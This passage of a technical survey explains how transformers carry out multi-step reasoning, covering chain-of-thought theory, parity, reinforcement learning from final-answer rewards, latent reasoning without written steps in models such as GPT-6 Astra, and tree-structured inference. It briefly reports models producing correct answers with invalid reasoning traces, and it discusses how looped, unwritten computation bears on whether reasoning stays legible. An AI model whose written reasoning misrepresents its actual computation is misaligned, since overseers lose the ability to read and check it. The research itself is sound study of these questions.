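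N(ε, δ) = maxᵢ Nᵢ(ε/cₖ, δ/k)

(Strictly, a sum of k errors requires ε/(k·cₖ), but k is fixed, so this changes only a constant.) As with the two-stage target networks, the formula uses a maximum rather than a sum because the steps share their demonstrations.

The constant cₖ can be large. Even if no predictor magnifies the errors in its input, cₖ doubles with every step and reaches 1,024 for ten steps. The authors warn that the theorem doesn't hold if k keeps growing, since errors could then accumulate exponentially. Splitting the hardest step makes it easier to learn but also lengthens the chain.

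They tested this trade-off on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each task applied a hidden series of additions, subtractions and multiplications to two integers, and the prompt contained ten demonstrations. Some demonstrations showed the result of every operation, while others merged several operations into one step.

| Operations in the task | Operations in the hardest step | GPT-4o's success rate |
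|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 6% |
| 8 | 1 | 56% |

Merging two operations hurt performance more than writing out eight. But performance still fell on longer chains when every operation was visible, which is consistent with the warning about accumulated errors.

### A task that needs the steps

Parity is the standard example of a hard task. The input is a list of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the output is the product of a hidden selection of them. Changing any selected number flips the output's sign, and the other numbers have no effect.

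The learner described above can't learn parity from input-output pairs when n is large. It can only produce combinations of its K fixed features. There are 2ⁿ possible parities, and on random inputs they are uncorrelated with one another, so K features capture on average at most K/2ⁿ of a parity's variation. For 20 numbers and 1,000 features, this limit is about 0.1 per cent, however many demonstrations the learner is given.

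The impossibility applies only to this type of learner. If the data contain no errors, a version of the usual method for solving simultaneous equations can find the hidden selection from slightly more than n input-output pairs.

Yang, Li and Wipf add one intermediate step, which copies the selected numbers and replaces the rest with 1. If the input is (−1, 1, −1, −1) and the first and third numbers are selected, this step gives (−1, 1, −1, 1), and multiplying these numbers gives the answer, 1. Both the intermediate step and the multiplication are now learnable. The intermediate step treats each number separately, and the multiplication is the same for every parity, so a single fixed feature can represent it.

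However, the intermediate step nearly reveals the secret. Wherever the input is −1, the step shows whether that number counts, so each random demonstration settles about half of the positions. This shifts most of the difficulty to writing the demonstrations.

With 100 demonstrations and four of ten numbers selected, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 54 per cent without the written step to 94 per cent with it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When all ten numbers were selected, the rate was 51 per cent without the written step and 50 per cent with it. In that case, the written step just copies the input and leaves the whole task for the second step. In the theory, the second step counts as easy because it never changes, but GPT-4o evidently couldn't multiply ten signs reliably without writing more down.

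### What does training find?

The hardest-step theorem is another existence proof, but in *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove that training a very small model does produce a transformer that works step by step. Their model has one layer with a single softmax attention head and no feedforward block. Each task applies K functions in sequence to items from a fixed set of M patterns. Every token position holds the input and output of one step, plus a label for the step's place in the chain. The training prompts contain complete, correct chains, and the model has to predict the query's next step.

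In the first phase of training, the head stops attending to positions that belong to other steps. In the second, it concentrates on the remaining positions whose input matches the query's current input, and copies their output. The head thus learns a form of the filtering that *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* built by hand, but a lookup follows the filtering instead of a regression. The model can't complete a step unless some demonstration shows the same input at that step.

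If a fraction α of the demonstrations share the query's input pattern, the number of demonstrations needed in each training prompt grows in proportion to 1/α, and the number of training prompts needed grows in proportion to 1/α². The trained model also handles new tasks on new patterns, as long as those patterns overlap enough with the training patterns. In simulations with three layers and two heads per layer, at least one head in every layer developed the same behaviour.

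The demonstrations in the test prompts can contain noise and wrong steps, as long as the correct output of each step is still the most common one. Suppose there are two patterns, A and B. The first step should leave a pattern unchanged and the second should swap it for the other, so A should become B. The demonstrations get the first step right 60 per cent of the time. In the second step, they turn A into B 60 per cent of the time and B into A 80 per cent of the time.

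A demonstration that starts from A ends at A with probability 0.6×0.4 + 0.4×0.8 = 0.56. Most input-output pairs therefore show the wrong answer, and adding more pairs only makes that answer look more certain. When the steps are visible, the model follows the majority at each step, going from A to A and then from A to B, the correct answer.

Errors still make the prompt longer. The number of demonstrations that guarantees success is proportional to

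log M / (α′·τ·ρ)²

Here α′ is the share of demonstrations that match the query's input, and ρ measures how far the correct output of each step leads over the alternatives. τ is the lowest probability, across starting patterns, that every step in a demonstration is correct. If each of ten steps is right 90 per cent of the time, τ is about 0.35, which alone raises the requirement eightfold. If a wrong output is the most common one at some step, the guarantee no longer applies, and a model that follows the majority would learn the mistake. Cui and colleagues similarly found that a model that uses the whole chain is more sensitive to errors in the demonstrations' intermediate steps than to errors in their final answers.

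### Chains built from separate fragments

In these results, the model learns the content of each step from the prompt. A model may instead already know the steps and lack only their order. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained transformers on short pieces of longer chains to test whether they could connect the pieces.

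In a small version of the task, B is always A + 1 and C is always B + 2. A training sequence might read "A=100, Z=3, B=101, H=1", where Z and H are distractors with random values. Other sequences contain B and C, but none contains all three letters of the chain. At test time, the prompt shows a complete chain, such as "A=100, B=101, C=103", and then begins a new one with "A=105". The model has to continue with B=106 and C=108.

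Without a demonstration, three-layer models gave the right value for a letter when they had the correct chain up to that point, but they almost never produced the letters in the right order. One demonstration raised accuracy sharply by showing the models the order, since their weights already encoded the arithmetic. Further demonstrations added little or even lowered accuracy.

Accuracy depended on the relative knowledge ratio, which is the length of the training fragments divided by the length of the full chain. Models did poorly below a ratio of 0.3 and almost perfectly at or above it, so three-letter fragments were enough for a ten-letter chain. Larger models, with up to 36 layers, showed the same pattern. The threshold is an empirical result from this artificial task, and no theory predicts it.

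Yin and Wang also conclude that the ability requires at least two layers and two heads per layer. On chains of five letters, a model of that size got every chain right. Models with two layers and one head, or one layer and two heads, still completed about 77 per cent of the test chains, so the minimum isn't a sharp boundary. A model with one layer and one head completed 2 per cent.

The second layer matters because the model follows the order with a variant of the induction circuit. In the first layer, each comma collects the names of the two letters before it, so the comma after "B=101" in the demonstration holds both A and B. In the second layer, the comma after "A=105" finds that earlier comma and retrieves B as the next letter. The model then attends to A's value and adds 1 to get B's value. About 74 to 84 per cent of the time, linear probes could recover the value of the letter that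 the calculation depended on, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for other letters. The attention patterns and probe results fit this account well, but this evidence is correlational.

Two theories from 2026 apply the same idea to language models. In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues argue that worked demonstrations let a model break a problem into subtasks it mastered in pretraining. Tong and colleagues add that the choice of steps matters. In their test, a 3-billion-weight Llama model added seven-digit numbers much better when the steps used six-digit addition, which it had mastered. When the steps still required seven-digit addition, it did worse than with no steps. But they had trained the model on 500,000 examples of the six-digit method and none of the other, so the unfamiliar format may explain part of the difference.

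### Does a longer chain need more examples?

Several results from 2026 directly address the length of the chain. They concern how many example chains of T tokens any learner needs, whether or not it is a transformer, assuming that one unknown rule produces every token from the text so far.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, prove that the number of training examples needed doesn't depend on the chain's length, T, if the learner sees complete chains. If it sees only the final tokens, the number can grow with T at almost any rate up to linear, depending on the family of rules. Both results require the family to have a finite VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a rule matching every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

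*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) gives a simple method that needs the fewest possible example chains. For chains of zeros and ones, that number is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The method draws several random samples from the example chains, finds a rule for each sample that reproduces every chain in it, and chooses each new token by a vote among the rules. For chains of 1,000 tokens and a 5 per cent chance of failure, 16 rules are enough.

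Voting helps because different rules can fail at different steps, as long as most of them are right at each step. A single rule has to be right at all T steps, and for some families of rules this makes the number of examples needed grow with log T.

These results are consistent with the exponential constant in the hardest-step theorem, where a step can produce a slightly wrong number and later steps can magnify the error. A token, by contrast, is either right or wrong, and a right one passes on no error. If the rule is random, small errors in its probabilities do add up. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) uses a sum over the steps to prove that learning a chain of M steps then takes no more examples than learning one step to an accuracy of ε/M.

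### When nobody supplies correct steps

The hardest-step theorem and the results on complete chains all assume that every intermediate step is correct. Li, Lu and colleagues allow errors in the test prompts but train on correct chains. Correct steps take a lot of work to write, so developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own steps and a checker rewards it only for the final answer.

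Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a model that already has the necessary skills and must learn which one to use at each step. Learning depends on the task-advantage ratio, which is the probability of a correct final answer if the model uses a given skill at a given step, divided by the probability if it doesn't. Training makes the skill more likely at that step if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. When the correct skill has a clear advantage at every step, training time grows roughly with the square of the chain's length.

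Parity offers almost no such advantage. Suppose the model decides at random whether to include each of the n numbers. A correct decision helps only if all the other decisions are correct too, because otherwise the answer is right half the time either way. The ratio is therefore 1 + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With 20 numbers, it exceeds 1 by about two in a million, and the training time grows exponentially with n. A written step that reveals the selection would remove this obstacle.

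A poor starting model can also learn the wrong steps. In one example, the model should write "1" twice, which always earns the reward, but writing "2" twice also earns it half the time. Let p be the initial probability of writing "1" at each step. Starting with "1" then leads to a reward with probability p, and starting with "2" does so with probability (1 − p)/2. The first probability is larger only if p is above 1/3. If p is below 1/3, the model learns to write "2" twice and its success rate stays at 50 per cent.

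Easier examples can provide the training signal that a hard task lacks. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to find the end of a chain of linked points, rewarding it only for the correct endpoint. They prove that the model learns to follow the links one by one if enough training examples start near the end, and that it then also solves longer examples. Without those short examples, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training.

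A model can give a correct answer with invalid steps, even when it was trained on correct ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that, on its hardest artificial school mathematics problems, 31.6 per cent of correct answers came with invalid steps. When 10 per cent of the tokens in some sentences of the training steps were shuffled, models were almost as accurate as those trained on clean steps, but none of the chains of steps they wrote passed verification. The models trained on shuffled steps may still have done useful computation in their layers.

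## Can layers do the work of written steps?

Layers can replace written steps if the steps fit into one forward pass and the model learns to arrange them there. Researchers have proved a good deal about how many steps fit, but learning to arrange them is a separate problem, and for some tasks it is harder.

### How many steps fit into one pass

Steps require extra depth only when they depend on the results of earlier steps. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a network that adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs and so on, needs ten rounds. Transformers are good at this kind of parallel work, but their fixed number of layers limits how many steps they can do in sequence.

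*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* puts upper limits on this budget for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The measure is the longest run of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, in which each depends on the previous result. For the version with 27 billion weights, the limit is 11,322 operations plus 20 for every doubling of the text's length, which comes to 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the text therefore adds less than 0.2 per cent. These operations are far smaller than steps of reasoning, since a single matrix multiplication takes about a dozen of them in sequence.

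Each written token adds another pass through the layers, but the token itself carries little information forward. A choice among 100,000 vocabulary entries carries about 17 bits, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers, so a long calculation has to spread its intermediate results over many tokens.

Complexity theorists describe the limits by sorting problems into classes. One class, TC⁰, contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power written tokens add in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

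| Written tokens, for an input of length n | What transformers of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need memory that grows no faster than log n |
| About n | All regular languages (patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check), but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class |
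| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The proofs for longer chains typically have the transformer simulate a simple computer. The written tokens record the computer's internal state and memory, and each step of the computer becomes a short piece of the chain.

Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is a standard example of a problem that seems to need written steps. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses the TC⁰ limit to argue that no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for networks of every size. The argument depends on TC⁰ being smaller than certain other complexity classes, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. A particular model could still handle small networks. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results are existence proofs, so they don't establish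 what a model can learn through training.

### Parity as a chain and as a tree

Parity shows the difference between what a model can compute and what it can learn. The input is a list of bits, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the bits at a hidden set of positions. For example, if the input is (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1) and the hidden positions are the first, fourth, fifth and eighth, the selected bits are −1, −1, −1 and 1, so the answer is −1.

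A written chain can take in one bit at a time:

1. −1 × −1 = 1
2. 1 × −1 = −1
3. −1 × 1 = −1

A tree multiplies the bits in pairs. In the first round, −1 × −1 = 1 and −1 × 1 = −1, and both products can be computed in parallel. In the second round, 1 × −1 = −1. For k selected bits, the chain takes k − 1 steps and the tree takes log₂ k rounds, so with 1,024 bits the chain takes 1,023 steps and the tree takes 10 rounds. If each layer handles one round, a fairly shallow transformer can replace a very long chain.

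Parity doesn't need the tree either. The product is −1 when the number of selected −1s is odd, and a TC⁰ circuit can count them at a fixed depth. But *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) describes a tighter limit, AC⁰, for fixed-depth transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits. AC⁰ circuits can't count this way or compute parity.

Learning parity from inputs and answers alone is much harder than computing it, since selecting almost the right input bits does no better than guessing. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove that this difficulty leaves a broad class of gradient-based methods with about the same error as a model that always answers zero, when the methods use a polynomial number of examples and updates.

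Intermediate products break the parity problem into small searches. If the parity depends on 16 of 30 bits, there are about 145 million possible sets of 16, but only 435 pairs of bits that a given first-round product could come from. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update when training supplies the correct intermediate products, though the trained model still has to write these products out when it is used.

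### Removing the written steps

Researchers had already tried to keep the benefit of such training without the written steps. In 2023, Deng and colleagues introduced implicit chain of thought, in which a model carries out the steps in its activations. Their 2024 method fine-tunes a model on complete chains, then gradually removes the intermediate steps until the model answers directly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that the method worked on practical reasoning tasks, but that nobody understood when or how a model learns to do the removed steps internally.

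Huang and colleagues give the first theoretical analysis, using parity. Their curriculum removes a whole round of the tree at a time. In the four-bit example, it has two phases:

1. The training sequence contains the eight input bits, followed by the two first-round products and the answer. Layer 1 learns which two bits to multiply for each product.
2. Zeros replace the two products. Layer 1 still computes them at the positions where they used to stand, and layer 2 learns to multiply them.

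With 16 selected bits, there are four phases. The second hides eight products, the third hides four more, and the fourth hides two more. Removing one token at a time would take 15 phases.

The mathematics shows how a layer finds the right pair. At first it attends equally to all the bits it can see, and its feedforward function acts roughly like squaring their average. Squaring a sum produces the product of every pair of terms. Over many examples, the right pair's product always matches the target, while other products match about half the time. The gradient therefore raises attention to just those two positions. Once the layer gives each a weight of one half, a fixed function φ finishes the calculation:

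φ((a + b)/2) = a·b, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1

Two equal bits average to 1 or −1, which gives 1. Two different bits average to 0, which gives −1.

The theorem covers a transformer with L = log₂ k layers, where k is a power of two and grows in proportion to the input length n. One gradient update per phase is enough if the number of examples per phase grows slightly faster than n². For large n, the trained model almost certainly computes the parity in one forward pass, with an error that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

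The guarantee depends on a heavily simplified transformer. Training changes only the attention weights, which depend only on position. The researchers replace the usual feedforward block with a fixed function φ, and they round the attention weights to whole numbers after each update so that later phases don't disturb layers that have already learned their part. They also restrict which positions each layer can attend to. Most importantly, preset gates determine which round of the tree each layer computes. Without these gates, averaging many random bits gives nearly zero, φ turns this into −1 almost everywhere, and later layers can hardly tell the positions apart.

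The model learns which bits belong together, but Huang and colleagues built in the rule of one round per layer. The hidden selection stays the same throughout training, so the model stores it in its weights instead of inferring it from demonstrations. The model no longer writes anything, but the zeros still give it k − 1 extra positions for computation.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on a four-layer version of the same architecture, with 30 input bits, 16 of them selected. The error jumped each time the curriculum removed a round of products, then quickly fell back to almost zero. After 2,000 updates the model got every held-out example right, and each layer attended to the two correct positions for every product in its round. They acknowledge that using the curriculum on language models would require some way to decide which steps to remove together, since ordinary reasoning isn't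 already organized as a tree.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. It starts with the running products of the chain and removes them from the left until only the answer remains. Parity therefore doesn't require the log₂ k layers that the tree uses. The group products that He and colleagues studied are a better test of depth. The order matters in a series of reshufflings of five objects, so counting isn't enough, and theorists don't expect any fixed depth to suffice for every length.

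### How far current models get without writing

Tests on language models usually count hops, which are lookups that each need the answer to the one before. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 on prompts that contained the lookup tables. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop questions. Repetition probably helps because information flows only from earlier text to later text, so entries in the second copy can draw on everything in the first.

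Smaller models do poorly even on two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch, the largest with 8 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens of text. They answered direct questions about birth years almost perfectly. When the answer required an unstated step through another person, only the largest transformers reached about 50 per cent, and most models were close to guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest models' advantage.

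GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does far better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attempted competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. The institute estimated that Astra has a 50% chance of solving problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

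*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates the horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, using a broader set of 37 benchmarks. Because Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, the analysis added ten imaginary harder benchmarks and made the questionable assumption that Astra would score zero on each. Without these additions, the central estimate was 2.5 hours. Astra's abilities were also very uneven, scoring 77 per cent on competition mathematics but 31 per cent on sudoku and 15 per cent on KenKen, a related number puzzle. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to the number of steps, since a person may spend half an hour looking for an idea that the model simply recalls.

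In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani tested longer chains of facts more directly. One set of questions describes a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, then asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each version describes the city less directly than the last.

| How the question identifies the city | Lookups needed | Astra | Sol |
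|---|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The API reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model. But there were only 24 different prompts. Each percentage in the table comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably a model answers that question rather than its accuracy on questions of that length.

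### Why the scores don't reveal the mechanism

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that Astra is partly a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. Looping adds sequential steps without adding text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. OpenAI says it limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

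It is unclear how much the loops contribute. Baert, in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet on Baert's test, which asks for the final value of a variable after a long series of small calculations, Astra handled about seven times as many steps as GPT-4 and four times as many as Sol. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model a second chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Baert proposes that later tokens might also read results from the deeper loops of earlier ones, which would let the depth grow with the length of the text. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to tell whether either explanation is correct.

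Some of Astra's lead came from shortcuts. Baert found that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long calculation without doing every step, because multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others. When the calculations used only operations that don't skew the results this way, all the models did worse, and Astra's lead fell to about threefold.

A model that scores perfectly on long chains may not have taken the steps one after another. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly on a lookup benchmark with up to ten hops. If a prompt lists A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E, a transformer can first work out in parallel that A leads to C and C leads to E, then combine these to get from A to E. Ten hops would take four such rounds, much as the parity tree shortens a chain of multiplications.

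Adding filler text to the prompt (the numbers from 1 to 500) raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no useful results, but they give the layers more positions to work in. In an ordinary transformer, the extra positions add parallel computation but hardly any depth, so longer sequences of steps can't explain every improvement in scores without written reasoning.

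Whether a model can combine two facts without written steps also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to combine two newly learned facts without a chain of thought if the facts came from separate training documents. They succeeded when both facts appeared in the same document or in the prompt, or when they had learned one of the facts in pretraining. A single two-hop score can therefore reflect how the model learned the facts as much as any general ability to take two steps.

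Astra's accuracy on Subramani's Danube questions fell from 62 to 20 per cent in the longest version, so the extra lookup evidently made the question harder. If Astra had simply linked Einstein's birthplace with the final answer, that version should have been about as easy as the others. We can't tell from the scores whether Astra worked out "Ulm" and then "Danube" in successive layers or weighed several clues at once, so researchers also look for traces of the intermediate answers in the activations.

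## Do layers climb a hierarchy one level at a time?

Small transformers trained on tree-structured data work upwards through the tree, so later layers hold information about higher levels. But one layer doesn't always correspond to one level, and in some networks the later layers work back down the tree. Researchers generate these trees themselves, so they know every intermediate answer and can look for each one in the activations.

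### Sequences generated by a tree

The process starts with a single symbol, the root, which produces a pair of symbols. Each of those produces another pair, and so on for a fixed number of levels. After four levels, there are 16 final symbols, called leaves, and the model receives only these. Linguists use similar grammars to describe sentences, splitting clauses into phrases and phrases into words, though the trees of real sentences vary in shape.

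The grammar sets which pairs each symbol can produce, and how often. A small example has two symbols, A and B.

| Parent | Pair it produces | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A A | 0.5 |
| A | B B | 0.5 |
| B | A B | 0.9 |
| B | B A | 0.1 |

Each pair has only one possible parent, so anyone who knows the grammar and sees all the leaves can work back to the root with certainty. If a leaf is missing, the hidden symbols can only be inferred probabilistically.

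### Belief propagation on four leaves

Suppose the leaves are A ? B B, and the root is equally likely to be A or B. Belief propagation finds the exact probability of every unknown symbol by passing messages between neighbours in the tree. An upward message has one number for each possible value of a symbol, which measures how well that value explains the leaves below. The message for a parent with value a combines those of its two children:

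m(a) = Σ P(a → b c) · m_left(b) · m_right(c)

The sum covers every pair of values b and c that the children could have.

1. The right-hand pair is B B. Only A produces this pair, so the right parent must be A.
2. The left-hand pair is either A A or A B. A produces the first with probability 0.5, and B produces the second with probability 0.9. The left parent's message is therefore 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B.
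3. Since the right parent is A, the root produced either A A or B A. If the root is A, the first pair has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying by the left parent's message gives 0.5×0.5 = 0.25. If the root is B, the second pair gives 0.1×0.9 = 0.09. The root is therefore A with probability 0.25/0.34, or 74 per cent.

Filling in the missing leaf takes a second, downward pass. The message from the root to the left parent uses only evidence from the right-hand side, which gives 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. One step further down, the missing leaf gets 0.5×0.5 = 0.25 for A and 0.1×0.9 = 0.09 for B. The probability that it is A is therefore 74 per cent, the same as for the root, because with these leaves the root is A exactly when the missing leaf is A.

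Without the distant right-hand pair, the left parent would be A with a probability of 70 per cent, and the missing leaf would be A with a probability of only 56 per cent. That pair can affect the missing leaf only through the root, so a model that had learned the grammar but did not use its top level would give the wrong probability.

### Do trained transformers match it?

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, trained transformers on trees with 16 leaves and four possible symbols. The networks had four layers, one for each level of the tree, and one attention head per layer. Unlike most language models, they could attend to leaves on both sides of a position. Some networks had to predict the symbol at the root, and others had to fill in one masked leaf.

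The researchers also generated filtered data by cutting the dependencies above a chosen level. In one version, the four symbols two levels below the root depend only on the root and not on each other, so strong correlations remain only within blocks of four leaves. Each version has its own exact form of belief propagation.

With enough training data, the networks matched the accuracy of belief propagation on both tasks. In a more demanding test, networks trained on filtered data were tested on the full tree, where assumptions suited to the filtered data are wrong. On the root task, the networks and the form of belief propagation designed for filtered data had the same, lower accuracy. This is much stronger evidence that they use similar methods than a match on familiar data, where any good method would come close to the optimum.

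The networks also matched the exact probabilities, although their training gave them only the correct symbols. For masked leaves, they did so even on random sequences that the grammar would rarely or never produce, but with more scatter.

As with transformers that match least squares, similar outputs don't show how the network computes them. The attention patterns give a first clue. In networks trained to fill in masked leaves on the full tree, the early layers mainly connected neighbouring leaves and the later ones connected larger blocks, which is the same order in which belief propagation combines the leaves. When the researchers filtered the data, attention stayed roughly within the blocks that were still correlated.

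Garnier-Brun and colleagues then trained probes to read each leaf's ancestors from the activations at its position. The probes were accurate for ancestors up to the level that matched the layer, and less accurate above it. At layer 2, for example, they recovered a leaf's parent and grandparent more accurately than higher ancestors. A single leaf doesn't determine its grandparent, so attention must already have brought in information from the other leaves.

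These probes were small neural networks, so they could have computed some ancestors themselves. But every layer's probe had the same design and training data, so the probes' own computation can't explain the difference between layers. The order also stayed the same when the researchers trained the probes on only the first and last positions and tested them on all 16.

The networks learned the levels in the same order during training. Their predictions first resembled those of belief propagation without the tree's intermediate levels, then reflected correlations over increasingly long distances. On the masked-leaf task, accuracy rose in clear steps. The rise took about 1,000 passes through the training data, compared with about ten for learning to name the root, where the training labels give direct information about the top of the tree.

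None of this shows that a network needs one layer per level. On the root task, three layers did almost as well as four, and only the one-layer network needed far more data. But that task is a lenient test, because the final readout receives all 16 positions and can do some of the combining itself. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also didn't patch or ablate activations, so they show the order in which information appears but not whether later layers depend on that information.

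### How four layers can replace eight steps

The four-layer networks filled in masked leaves about as accurately as belief propagation, which is optimal for this task. Ordinary belief propagation needs about four steps up a four-level tree and four steps down. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) equates each layer with one round of message passing, which would require enough layers to cover the longest path across the tree, more than these networks had.

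Garnier-Brun and colleagues prove that four layers can be enough. In their construction, each position carries a table that lists what every possible ancestor would imply for the leaf. In the example with leaves A ? B B, the first layer produces this table for the missing leaf:

| If the left parent is | Missing leaf is A | Missing leaf is B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 |

In the second layer, attention brings in the message from the right-hand pair, and the feedforward block replaces the parent with the root. A root of A requires a left parent of A and has a factor of 0.5, and a root of B requires a left parent of B and has a factor of 0.1:

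| If the root is | Missing leaf is A | Missing leaf is B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 |

Adding up the columns gives 0.25 and 0.09, as before, with no downward pass. The network doesn't have to determine the root first, because it has already computed the consequences of every possible root.

This saves layers but takes more memory. For four symbols, the table needs 16 numbers at each position instead of four. The construction uses 28 numbers in all, well below the 128 available in the trained networks. Garnier-Brun and colleagues don't claim that the trained networks use this table.

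### The grammar is already in the weights

These networks infer hidden symbols, but they don't learn a new rule from the prompt. The grammar stays the same throughout training and testing, so a network can store it in its weights. The only unknowns in a new sequence are its hidden symbols.

The tests on mismatched data showed this difference, as the networks kept applying assumptions from their training data even when these were wrong for the test data. They processed one sequence at a time, so they had little evidence that the rules had changed.

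Learning the grammar in context would be a different task. Given a prompt with many sequences from an unfamiliar grammar, the model would have to work out the rules, for example that B produces A B 90 per cent of the time, and then use them to infer the hidden symbols of a new sequence.

The results on trees are good evidence that layers can infer the levels of a hidden structure in order, but weak evidence about how a model learns an unknown function. Raj and Reddy get closer to in-context learning by arranging the possible tasks in a tree, rather than the symbols of a sequence.

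### Models that read from left to right

Language models usually have access only to the current and earlier tokens, so they can't identify a pair's hidden parent symbol with certainty until they reach the second leaf. An early part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023, found that such models encode each hidden symbol almost exactly where its stretch of text ends.

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a five-layer model on trees with five levels and 32 leaves, and examined what each layer encoded. They generated the trees with the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of randomly chosen grammars with separate rules for each level. After the first layer, every second position encoded the parent of the pair it had just completed. After the second layer, every fourth position encoded a grandparent.

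Layers 3 and 4 matched the prediction less closely. Layer 3 already encoded part of a symbol that should have appeared only in layer 4, and some symbols remained readable for longer than predicted. Cagnetta and Acevedo also found that the model learned the levels in stages during training, as Garnier-Brun and colleagues had found.

A causal model that works up the tree may also have to work back down. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to predict the next leaf of a tree with L levels. The full method passes messages up and then down, which takes 2L − 1 steps, or seven for a four-level tree. The shortcut takes L + 1 steps, or five, because a single layer does the whole downward pass at the end. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* gives a construction whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length,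 and reports that trained transformers closely resemble it.

The method depended on the training data. Doshi and colleagues trained eight-layer models on two artificial languages that shared the upper levels of their grammar. When no sentence mixed the languages, the models resembled the shortcut. When the researchers switched parts of sentences into the other language with a probability of 10 per cent, the models resembled the full method. In these models, the highest levels were most prominent in the middle layers, and the later layers returned to the details of the next token.

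The shortcut also works only when the tree's shape is known in advance. Models trained on trees of varying shape used the full method, and Doshi and colleagues expect models trained on natural language to do the same. Models with more layers than they needed spread the calculation over all of them, so the order of the steps is more stable than the layer at which each one happens. Linear maps from the models' activations to the messages of belief propagation support this account, but this evidence is correlational.

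*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) comes closer to showing one level per layer, but for deep convolutional networks rather than transformers. It proves that each layer can learn a usable substitute for the rules of one level. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring inputs by design, while a transformer has to learn which positions to combine.

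The evidence is less direct in pretrained language models. Cagnetta and Acevedo examined five of them and found that features in deeper layers tended to stay active over longer stretches of text, although the length levelled off or fell slightly towards the final layers. Features that represent higher levels of a tree would behave this way, but so might features that represent other slowly changing properties, such as topic.

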